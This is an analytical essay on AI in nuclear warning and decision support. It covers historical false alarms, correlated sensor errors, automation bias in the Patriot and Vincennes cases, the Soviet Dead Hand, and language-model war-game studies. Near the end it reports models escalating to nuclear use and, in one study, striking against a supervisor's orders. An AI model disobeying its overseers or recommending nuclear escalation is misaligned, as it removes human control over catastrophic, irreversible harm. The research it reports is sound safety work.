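Strategic Command has described its plans for AI only in general terms. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said it was developing AI tools to support decisions that people would still make. His examples a month later were processing intelligence and knowing the condition of his own forces. If a president asked for something new, Cotton wanted to return with options in "a couple of minutes" rather than a couple of hours. He added that his headquarters did not have, and would never have, anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

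In a March 2025 statement to Congress, quoted by Hays, Cotton said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. He also mentioned a need for data scientists and "opportunities" to bring AI into nuclear systems, which suggests that much of the work had yet to begin. Mishra and Reiner see growing momentum, since the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review did not mention AI.

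Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI and autonomous systems among modernisation tasks at Strategic Command's 2026 symposium, Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. The list covered the whole Pentagon, so it is weak evidence about NC3. Neuman's proposal for message routing is evidence of Air Force thinking but does not commit Strategic Command.

Outside experts disagree about how much AI the system already contains. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Shanahan is a retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse intelligence with AI. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* states that early-warning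 sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Much of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since only some experts count fixed-rule software as AI. No public source confirms that a machine-learning model contributes to the formal judgement that a nuclear attack is under way.

Shanahan worries more about AI influencing nuclear decisions indirectly. Software that analyses images for conventional forces can affect an intelligence report, which can affect a nuclear briefing, and the people at the briefing may not know that AI played a part.

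### Four false alarms

Warning systems have falsely reported attacks several times. In the two American cases below, the sensors worked properly and the fault was in the computers that handled their data.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system, which Hays describes as a training tape error. Duty officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch, and called off the alert within several minutes. Senior officers held a threat assessment conference but did not proceed to a missile attack conference, the next step towards a presidential decision. Before the alert ended, fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president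 was not aboard.

On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then many more. The numbers kept changing and did not match those at the Pentagon, while NORAD's screens showed no attack. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip costing less than a dollar was changing some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews had started their engines by the time officers established from the sensors that there was no attack.

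On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He had no independent confirmation, because any missiles would still have been beyond the range of ground radars. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The radars later detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes. Much of this account comes from Petrov.

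On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising from the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, though on radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase that connects Russia's leader to the nuclear forces. Officers kept tracking the rocket until they saw that it was heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

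AI might have helped in some of these cases. A classifier trained on enough examples of reflected sunlight might have rejected the 1983 alarm, and Hays lists solar reflections among the false signals that developers want AI to filter out. Ordinary error-checking would have been enough to prevent the 1980 alarm, and the 1995 alarm could have been avoided if someone had forwarded a message. AI would probably have done worst in 1979, because the simulated data were designed to resemble a Soviet attack and a fusion program might well have reported one with high confidence. The officers learned that the warning was false because they could bypass the computers and ask the sensor stations.

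### How much a second sensor adds

A simplified calculation shows how much radar confirmation adds to a satellite alarm. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in any given hour is one in a million, or slightly under 1% a year. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours, or nearly once a year. These figures are illustrative because the real ones are secret or unknown.

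In 100 million hours there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them and also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so a single alarm would mean about a 1% chance of attack, even though the sensor is very accurate.

A second sensor that is equally accurate and entirely independent would confirm about 98 of the 99 detected attacks. Because its false alarm rate is one in 10,000, it would also give a false alarm during one of the first sensor's 10,000 false alarms. Both sensors would then give an alarm on 99 occasions, of which 98, or about 99%, would be real attacks.

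If the second sensor instead repeats one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms, both sensors report 1,000 false alarms alongside the 98 real attacks. The chance that an alarm from both sensors is real then falls to about 9%.

| How often the second sensor repeats the first one's false alarm | Chance of a real attack when both give an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent) | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
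| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| Always | 1% |

Two sensors with independent errors would both give a false alarm at the same time about once in 11,000 years, but this would happen about once in 11 years if one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms were repeated by the second. The shared errors account for the whole difference, since the sensors are equally accurate in both cases.

A shared AI layer could cause satellites and radars to raise false alarms together in several ways. One model might process both the satellite and the radar data, so that a single fault creates the same false missile in both. Two separate models might have the same blind spots because developers trained them on the same simulated attacks. The software might also lower the radar's detection threshold after a satellite alarm, because the alarm raises the estimated probability of an attack. Random noise would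 then be more likely to pass as confirmation. In all these cases, officers would still see alarms from two sensors, but the alarms would not be independent.

The odds of an attack estimated before the alarm matter just as much. If a severe crisis raised them to one in a thousand per hour, an alarm from one sensor would mean about a 91% chance of attack. Software that wrongly forecast an attack could therefore make officers believe a false alarm that they would otherwise have dismissed. The forecast might also rely on the same satellite data as the alarm, in which case officers would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

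### Why testing cannot settle the question

Engineers can test whether a satellite detects rockets, because countries launch them often. But engineers have no real attacks to test on, and false alarms that register on two kinds of sensor should be extremely rare.

If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. They would need 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years, without a false alarm to show that one sensor gives fewer than one in 10,000 hours. They would need about 34,000 years to show directly that two sensors give false alarms at the same time less than once in 100 million hours. Each substantial change to the software would restart the test.

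Testers could instead measure each sensor's false-alarm rate separately and multiply the two, but this is valid only if the sensors are independent, and a shared AI layer puts that in doubt. To check independence, they could wait for one sensor to give false alarms and see whether the other repeats them. Confirming a repeat rate below one in 100 would take about 300 false alarms, or more than 300 years at the rate in the example.

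A faster method is to feed artificial faults into a copy of the system. Testers could replay the 1979 data, simulate reflected sunlight or corrupt a message, thousands of times a day. This would be well worth doing, but it would cover only faults that somebody has thought of. Shanahan notes that no existing model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

Strategic Command uses statistics to test the parts of NC3 that carry orders. Hayes (2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*) obtained a 2020 instruction that requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and carry it out in time. For one airborne link to the land-based missiles, a connection rate of 99% counts as fully satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable. Crews can practise this as often as they like, so the estimates are meaningful.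 But the test assumes that the order is valid, so it doesn't measure how well the system would prevent a launch based on a false warning. Hayes argues that AI would need further measures, including the reliability of its algorithms.

### Poor calibration, opacity and invented output

A warning model is well calibrated if, when it estimates a 90% chance of attack, the attack is real about 90% of the time. Training can easily upset this, because real attacks are so rare that developers would probably use simulated data with many more of them. If half the training examples were attacks, the model might start from a 50% chance of attack before any alarm. It would then estimate a 99.99% chance of attack from the same single alarm that means only 1% in the example above. Even with flawless sensor analysis, the estimate would be wrong because the starting assumption was too high by a factor of 500,000.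 Developers would need to know the true odds of an attack to correct for this, and nobody knows them.

Opacity would make such an error harder to notice. An officer who sees only "attack, 99.99%" cannot tell whether the number reflects strong evidence or an unrealistic assumption, and has just a few minutes to find out. Mishra and Reiner say planners have traditionally preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning people can follow and verify. But the present system is not fully transparent. Hayes quotes General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces but could not really explain why the system worked so well.

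At the 2025 symposium, Neuman said people must make sure the data are right, because an AI system's output is only as good as its input. They can do this only if they have information that has not passed through the same software. Otherwise, human approval adds little, especially since people under pressure tend to accept a machine's answer.

Invented output, another danger that the Federation of American Scientists lists, is mainly a problem with language models. In attack warning, a model summarising reports for a conference call might write that radar had confirmed the launch when no radar report had arrived, and officials could then believe that a second sensor had detected it. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that language models were too unreliable and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Newer models are considerably more capable, but if a model rarely invents things,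 its errors may be harder to guard against because readers have less reason to check. Shanahan recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A stricter rule would require software to copy each sensor's status directly from that sensor's report, without using a language model.

### The case for AI in attack warning

Supporters of AI in attack warning note that the present system has produced serious false alarms and that people are poor at handling large amounts of data in a few minutes. Agahi argues that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, check the sensor for faults and let officers concentrate on credible threats. Hays thinks clearer warning data could give more decision-makers more time to confer. If officers could rule out a false alarm in one minute instead of four, the president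 might never hear about it.

AI could make attack warnings much more reliable by reducing false alarms. If it cut each sensor's false alarms from one in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000, and the sensors remained independent, the chance that a single alarm meant a real attack would rise from about 1% to about 9%. A confirmed alarm would be real about 99.99% of the time.

If the same improvement came from one program shared by both sensors, however, and the second sensor repeated one in ten of the first sensor's remaining false alarms, a confirmed alarm would be real only half the time. Operators would see a tenth as many false alarms from each sensor, so the program would look very successful in daily use. But false alarms from both sensors at once, the most dangerous kind, would be 100 times more common than with the original independent sensors.

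The case is therefore stronger for separate AI tools. Different teams could build one for the satellites and another for the radars, using different training data, and each tool would produce its own assessment before any software combined them. Officers would also keep access to the original readings and a direct line to the sensor stations. This would cost more and lose some of the accuracy that comes from analysing all the data together. For nuclear warning, that would be worthwhile, because one system's confirmation of another is useful only if the two are independent.

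Accelerating decisions, which is Cotton's goal, could give a president several more minutes to think or allow a launch several minutes earlier, depending on how leaders use the faster analysis. Hays recommends putting resilience ahead of speed, partly because a faster process might go ahead before the second sensor had reported.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union went further towards automating nuclear retaliation than the United States is known to have done. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a surprise attack killed the Soviet leaders or cut them off from their forces. Blair, the former American launch officer, brought it to wide public attention in 1993. Later accounts rely heavily on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems.

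In those accounts, Perimeter works in this order:

1. During a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and ground shocks.
3. The system checks whether its links to the military leadership still work.
4. If it detects explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
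5. The crew fires command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they fly.

The command rockets are the best-established part. In a 1984 test, one reportedly transmitted an order that launched an unarmed intercontinental missile. The sensors and the transfer of authority are less well established, because the evidence for them comes mainly from a few former officers and designers.

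The central dispute is whether a person must approve a launch. Yarynich said that the designers had considered a fully automatic version but that the Soviet Union never adopted it, so the bunker crew made the final decision. Other accounts describe a system that can launch without anyone's approval. Even if Yarynich was right, the crew might have had little choice, since they would have been cut off from their superiors and under instructions to fire, with instruments indicating that nuclear weapons had exploded.

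Perimeter's current status is also uncertain. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it existed and was on duty. Russia has not published how it works now or whether it includes any AI. A few fixed rules would be enough to implement the logic described in the Soviet-era accounts, without AI.

Unlike launch on warning, Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions. Its defenders argue that this makes war by mistake less likely, because a leader who receives a doubtful warning can switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation will follow if the attack is real. The danger is that an unexpected event might meet several of the system's conditions at once. For example, a single accidental nuclear explosion near a communications centre could produce the flash, the shock and the loss of communications.

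ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, considers why Russia might need an automated nuclear chain of command when the United States does not. One likely reason is that Russia depends more on land-based missiles and fears an attack on its leaders in Moscow, while the United States keeps more of its warheads on submarines. A state has much less reason to build an automated system like Dead Hand if it is confident that its forces and chain of command would survive an attack.

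## How operators respond to machine recommendations

Decision-support software could put officers in much the same position as the bunker crew in Yarynich's account of Perimeter, who were formally able to refuse but had little reason to. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person can exercise judgement. In practice, the person must sometimes refuse, and must do so more often when the machine is wrong than when it is right.

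### Automation bias, distrust and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, warns that people may favour a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. This bias can lead to errors of commission, such as an officer firing at a false track, and errors of omission, such as an officer ignoring a strange radar return because the software did not flag it.

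Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency: people reject sound advice from a machine, sometimes despite evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

People who rarely do a task themselves can also lose the skill to judge a machine's advice about it. Most evidence for this comes from civilian work. Avery, discussing partly automated cars in the Arizona State Law Journal, cites decades of research showing that people perform poorly when they have to take over from a machine at the last moment. He lists loss of skill among the causes, along with complacency, inattention and automation bias.

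A simple calculation shows how each problem affects the value of an approval. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and an operator can accept or reject each one. If the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the operator rejects a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the correct ones, the final error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

| Operator | Wrong advice rejected (c) | Correct advice rejected (f) | Final errors if the machine makes 50 | Final errors if the machine makes 5 |
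|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 50 | 5 |
| Careful and skilled | 60% | 2% | 39 | 22 |
| Unskilled, rejects at random | 10% | 10% | 140 | 104 |
| Distrustful | 90% | 20% | 195 | 200 |

An operator who accepts every recommendation adds only delay, so the system might as well be automatic. An unskilled operator rejects some recommendations, which may look like diligence in the records, but the rejections are unrelated to whether the machine is right. A distrustful operator catches most of the machine's errors but also rejects many of its correct recommendations.

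The careful operator improves on the weaker machine's results but worsens the better machine's, because wrongly rejecting even 2% of 995 correct recommendations creates about 20 errors, more than the five the machine made. This count treats all errors as equally serious, but a check that prevented one false report of a nuclear attack would be well worth 20 short delays.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

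During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the loss of the Tornado.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight towards the battery. Such missiles home in on radar signals. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and fired when it received no answer.

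The software classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered the IFF query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

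The Tornado's IFF equipment sent no reply because of a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The missile battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, although a complete power failure would presumably have disabled both modes.

The crew had few other ways to check. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means separately from its battalion headquarters rather than without human operators. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture of the surrounding air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

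The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused their training on generic threats instead of false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have gone against their training, and it could have killed them if the aircraft had been a missile.

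It is debatable whether this was automation bias. The crew made the one check available and followed the rules for self-defence. They formally made the decision, but had almost nothing on which to base a refusal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues that when procedures tell people to trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not an individual's bias. By that standard, most of the responsibility for the loss of the Tornado lies with those who set the criteria, the training and the rules.

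The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his carrier on 2 April. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and a command centre then ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to launch status, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The two reports were not independent, because both came from Patriot radars presumably running much the same software, but their agreement may have looked like confirmation.

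The published summary of the US investigation did not explain why both batteries misidentified the jet. A Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database reported that the investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at the two batteries. However, CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had accompanied a Patriot unit during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. That suggests a problem with the system as well as with particular operators.

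The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, examined Patriot's performance in the whole war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success, as Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But the board also found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged.

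Friendly aircraft were two of the 11 targets in the board's account, or 18%, although two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of only about one in 20,000. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even very rare mistakes can make up a large share of the decisions to fire.

The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Even with more control, the operators who fired on the Tornado would not have known why it did not respond to IFF.

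### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to the usual account of the Navy's investigation, the ship's Aegis combat system recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian IFF code. Crew members reported a descending aircraft with a military code, and the captain believed an Iranian fighter was attacking.

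The machine's data were correct and the crew believed something else, so deference to the machine cannot explain this. Human misreading under stress is a much better explanation. Kahn and colleagues go further and cite the case as an example of harm from algorithm aversion, stating that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. That is probably too strong, because displaying an aircraft's height and code is different from recommending that a crew hold fire, and people who misread a display have not decided to distrust it.

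The remedy for a crew that distrusts a reliable machine is evidence of its reliability, whereas one that misreads it needs a clearer display, such as an arrow showing that an aircraft is climbing. Automatic firing may or may not have saved the airliner. With the correct data, software might have held fire, or its rules might have treated any unidentified aircraft approaching the ship as a threat, much as Patriot's broad criteria did in 2003.

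The CSET report's case studies include Army and Navy air-defence accidents, and compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. CSET concludes that organisations can reduce automation bias, but that accidents remain possible, especially under stress. It recommends that organisations review their policies as the technology changes. The comparison is only suggestive, because there were few accidents and the two services faced different threats.

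A later accident supports the warning about stress. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some of them systemic. The crew was also under added strain because a volley of Houthi drones and cruise missiles had come earlier than expected.

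### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Accident inquiries can't establish how often people follow bad advice, because nobody investigates the cases where an operator ignored it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea.

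Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

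In one study, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The last figure is based on few people, since the average score for knowledge and experience was only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance of switching by less than two percentage points.

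Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because the advice was often correct. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft (53%), hardly better than a coin toss. It is sensible for someone that unsure to follow a well-tested adviser.

Horowitz and Kahn assumed that military operators would perform this task much as the public did. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison included only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

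| Result | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds classed as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They were better at the task, which would help them notice mistakes, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets were also more sceptical of AI. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the public was clearly more likely to agree than disagree.

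The figures for rejecting correct advice deserve less weight because they probably include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets. This is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which should be about 524, since 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and the AI gave advice in four-ninths of them. Keeping an answer that the AI supports is not a rejection, so the true rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower and might differ between the two groups.

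The study cannot show that military training caused the cadets' better results. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The design also could not measure errors of omission. Most importantly, cadets aged about 22 identifying pictures on a screen are in a very different situation from an experienced crew that believes a missile is about to hit it.

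More accurate machines may make automation bias worse. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who almost never see a machine fail have little reason to keep checking it. The more accurate machine may still produce fewer errors overall, but people are less likely to catch the remaining ones.

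### What a working human check needs

The accidents and experiments suggest that, to check a machine's recommendations effectively, operators need time, independent information, a display of uncertainty, training and the authority to refuse without penalty. Some of these are much harder to provide than others when there are only minutes to decide.

Time is the most obvious shortage. In Blair's timeline, warning officers have about three minutes before they must report, and exposing the 1979 false alarm took several minutes. AI can also leave each person with more to check. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in an Army corps, using an AI targeting tool called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller group would have had about 100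 times as many to review.

Extra time helps operators little unless they get independent information. The Patriot crew would have learned nothing from watching the same symbol for another minute, unless the aircraft's path had changed. In a nuclear attack, radar confirmation would come too late for the warning officers' first report, though a president could wait for it.

Operators can read a display of uncertainty in seconds, so they can use it even when they must decide quickly. West Point cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was "extensively tested" as when it was still in training, while comparable members of the public barely distinguished between the two. This suggests some people can use information about reliability, perhaps because of training. But a poorly calibrated percentage could mislead officers, so a list of missing evidence would be safer. For a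 Patriot crew, the list might include the aircraft's failure to answer the IFF query and the battery's lack of a data link to headquarters.

Operators have to train beforehand, and their training should include cases where the machine is wrong. If a system makes one error in 1,000 recommendations and an operator handles ten a day, the operator will meet an error about once every 100 days. Trainers could therefore insert several false recommendations into every exercise, and sometimes switch the system off so that operators can still work without it. Senior leaders need to prepare too, and Shanahan wants them to study now how AI shapes the intelligence they receive, because they may have no time to ask in a crisis.

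Operators also need the authority to refuse a machine's recommendation before an engagement begins. In an automatic mode that authority may be useless, because the operator may have only seconds to notice a mistake and stop the interceptor.

Fear of punishment can undermine that authority. Suppose a warning officer expects 1,000 times more blame for dismissing a real attack than for passing on a false alarm. Passing on an alarm is then safer for the officer whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%. The single-sensor alarm in the earlier example had a 1% chance of being real, so the officer would pass it on. This may be reasonable for one officer, since someone more senior can look again. But if everyone in the chain reasons the same way, the president may receive an alarm that several people have approved without really judging whether it was real.

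Commanders can promise not to punish an honest refusal, but a Patriot crew that refuses to fire at a real anti-radiation missile may still die.

### When waiting for a person costs more

The strongest reply to demands for human control is that people also make mistakes on their own. The Vincennes crew had correct data and still shot down an airliner. Shanahan opposes giving AI any part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, yet he describes humans as highly fallible. In the calculation above, even the careful operator made the better machine less accurate. Adding a person to a system therefore does not guarantee fewer errors, and CSET accepts that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

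Some missile attacks also leave crews too little time for any of the checks described here. If ten missiles are one minute away, a crew that must approve each shot has six seconds for each. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control but accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic design. It expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, so crews would need to act fast against the missiles while taking more care over the aircraft.

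This argument is much weaker for nuclear retaliation, which can wait if a state's submarines are safe. Even for fast defences, people can use their judgement before an attack. In 2003, officers had far more than a minute in which they could have narrowed the Patriot criteria to Iraq's known weapons, loaded the missing IFF codes and routed returning aircraft away from the batteries.

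## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models can give bad advice, so researchers have tested what they recommend in a nuclear crisis by having them play simple war games or answer questions about invented emergencies. Outsiders cannot test a model inside a real nuclear command system, so these simulations are the main public evidence of how one might behave there.

### How the simulations work

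A researcher writes a scenario, such as a territorial dispute between two nuclear powers, and tells the model to act as a leader or an adviser. The model receives a list of permitted actions, picks one and usually gives a reason. In a game with several turns, a program works out the consequences, updates the description of the crisis and prompts the model again. Language models generate text partly at random, so researchers repeat each test to see how much the answers vary.

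Rivera and colleagues established the basic approach in 2024 with a game among eight invented countries. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer two-player games at King's College London. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions instead of running games, which allowed far more repetitions.

| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
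|---|---|---|---|
| Model's role | All eight countries | Leader of one of two invented nuclear powers | Adviser to a real state |
| Length | 14 simulated days | Up to 40 turns | One question |
| Permitted actions | 27 | 30 | 5 in crisis questions |
| Main measure | Points for each action, from −2 to 60 | Highest rung reached on a ladder numbered −95 to 1,000 | Share of answers that choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use |
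| Repetition | 10 runs of each simulation | 6 games for each pair of models | 5 runs of each prompt |

A points score is useful for comparing two versions of the same game, but it can hide the most important event. In a simple sum, 30 peace offers at −2 points each would cancel out one nuclear strike at 60. The highest rung reached shows the worst moment of a game but not how often such moments occurred, and longer games offer more chances to reach it. A share of answers gives a frequency but does not show how a crisis develops once the other side responds. None of these methods can show whether a model decided correctly, because nobody knows the right decision in an invented crisis.

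Detecting rare choices also takes many runs, just as detecting rare false alarms takes long tests. If a model recommends nuclear use in 1% of its answers to a question, five runs will include no such recommendation 95% of the time.

### Early results and human experts

Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model by rewarding answers that people prefer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. It adds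 that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, including nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's orders.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues themselves wrote, more cautiously, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" (quoted in Touchent, 2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*). Jensen and colleagues note that this game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models are more likely than experts to use nuclear weapons.

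Several of the early findings also hold for newer models, which still escalate in games, differ greatly from one another and respond to changes in the scenario. However, neither Payne nor Jensen's team had people complete the same tasks, so the comparison with human experts has not been extended to these models.

### The King's College London games

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totalling 329 turns. The two countries in the games resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while the other had a much larger army.

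Each turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words without their numbers.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
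| 125 or above: nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or above: "tactical use" | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or above: strategic threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000: all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of 14 games, counting both sides when a model played itself. GPT-5.2 changed most with the circumstances, reaching 450 in only one of six games without a deadline but in all eight with one. A model can therefore seem restrained in one test and not in another. Payne acknowledges that this comparison does not isolate the effect of time pressure, because the deadline games also used more threatening scenarios. In one, the leader was told that the enemy might launch within hours and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

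No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. The rules probably explain part of this. Each turn, the side with the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count dead civilians. All-out nuclear war ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. Conceding would usually have lost a side territory, though in a real crisis it might end the danger.

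### What the 95% figure counts

Payne uses the most widely repeated figure, 95% (20 of the 21 games), for two different counts. In one, both sides at least signalled a nuclear threat, for example by announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". In the other, at least one side reached 450 or above, which he describes as tactical nuclear use.

The second count may include games in which no country used nuclear weapons, because the ladder places two threats above actual use. Level 450 is a nuclear strike on a military target, while level 850 is a threat to destroy major cities and level 950 is a final warning. A country that went straight to 850 without firing anything would still count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne reports three strategic threats made before any country had used nuclear weapons. If these occurred in separate games and no strike followed, the number of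 games with nuclear use would be 17, or 81%.

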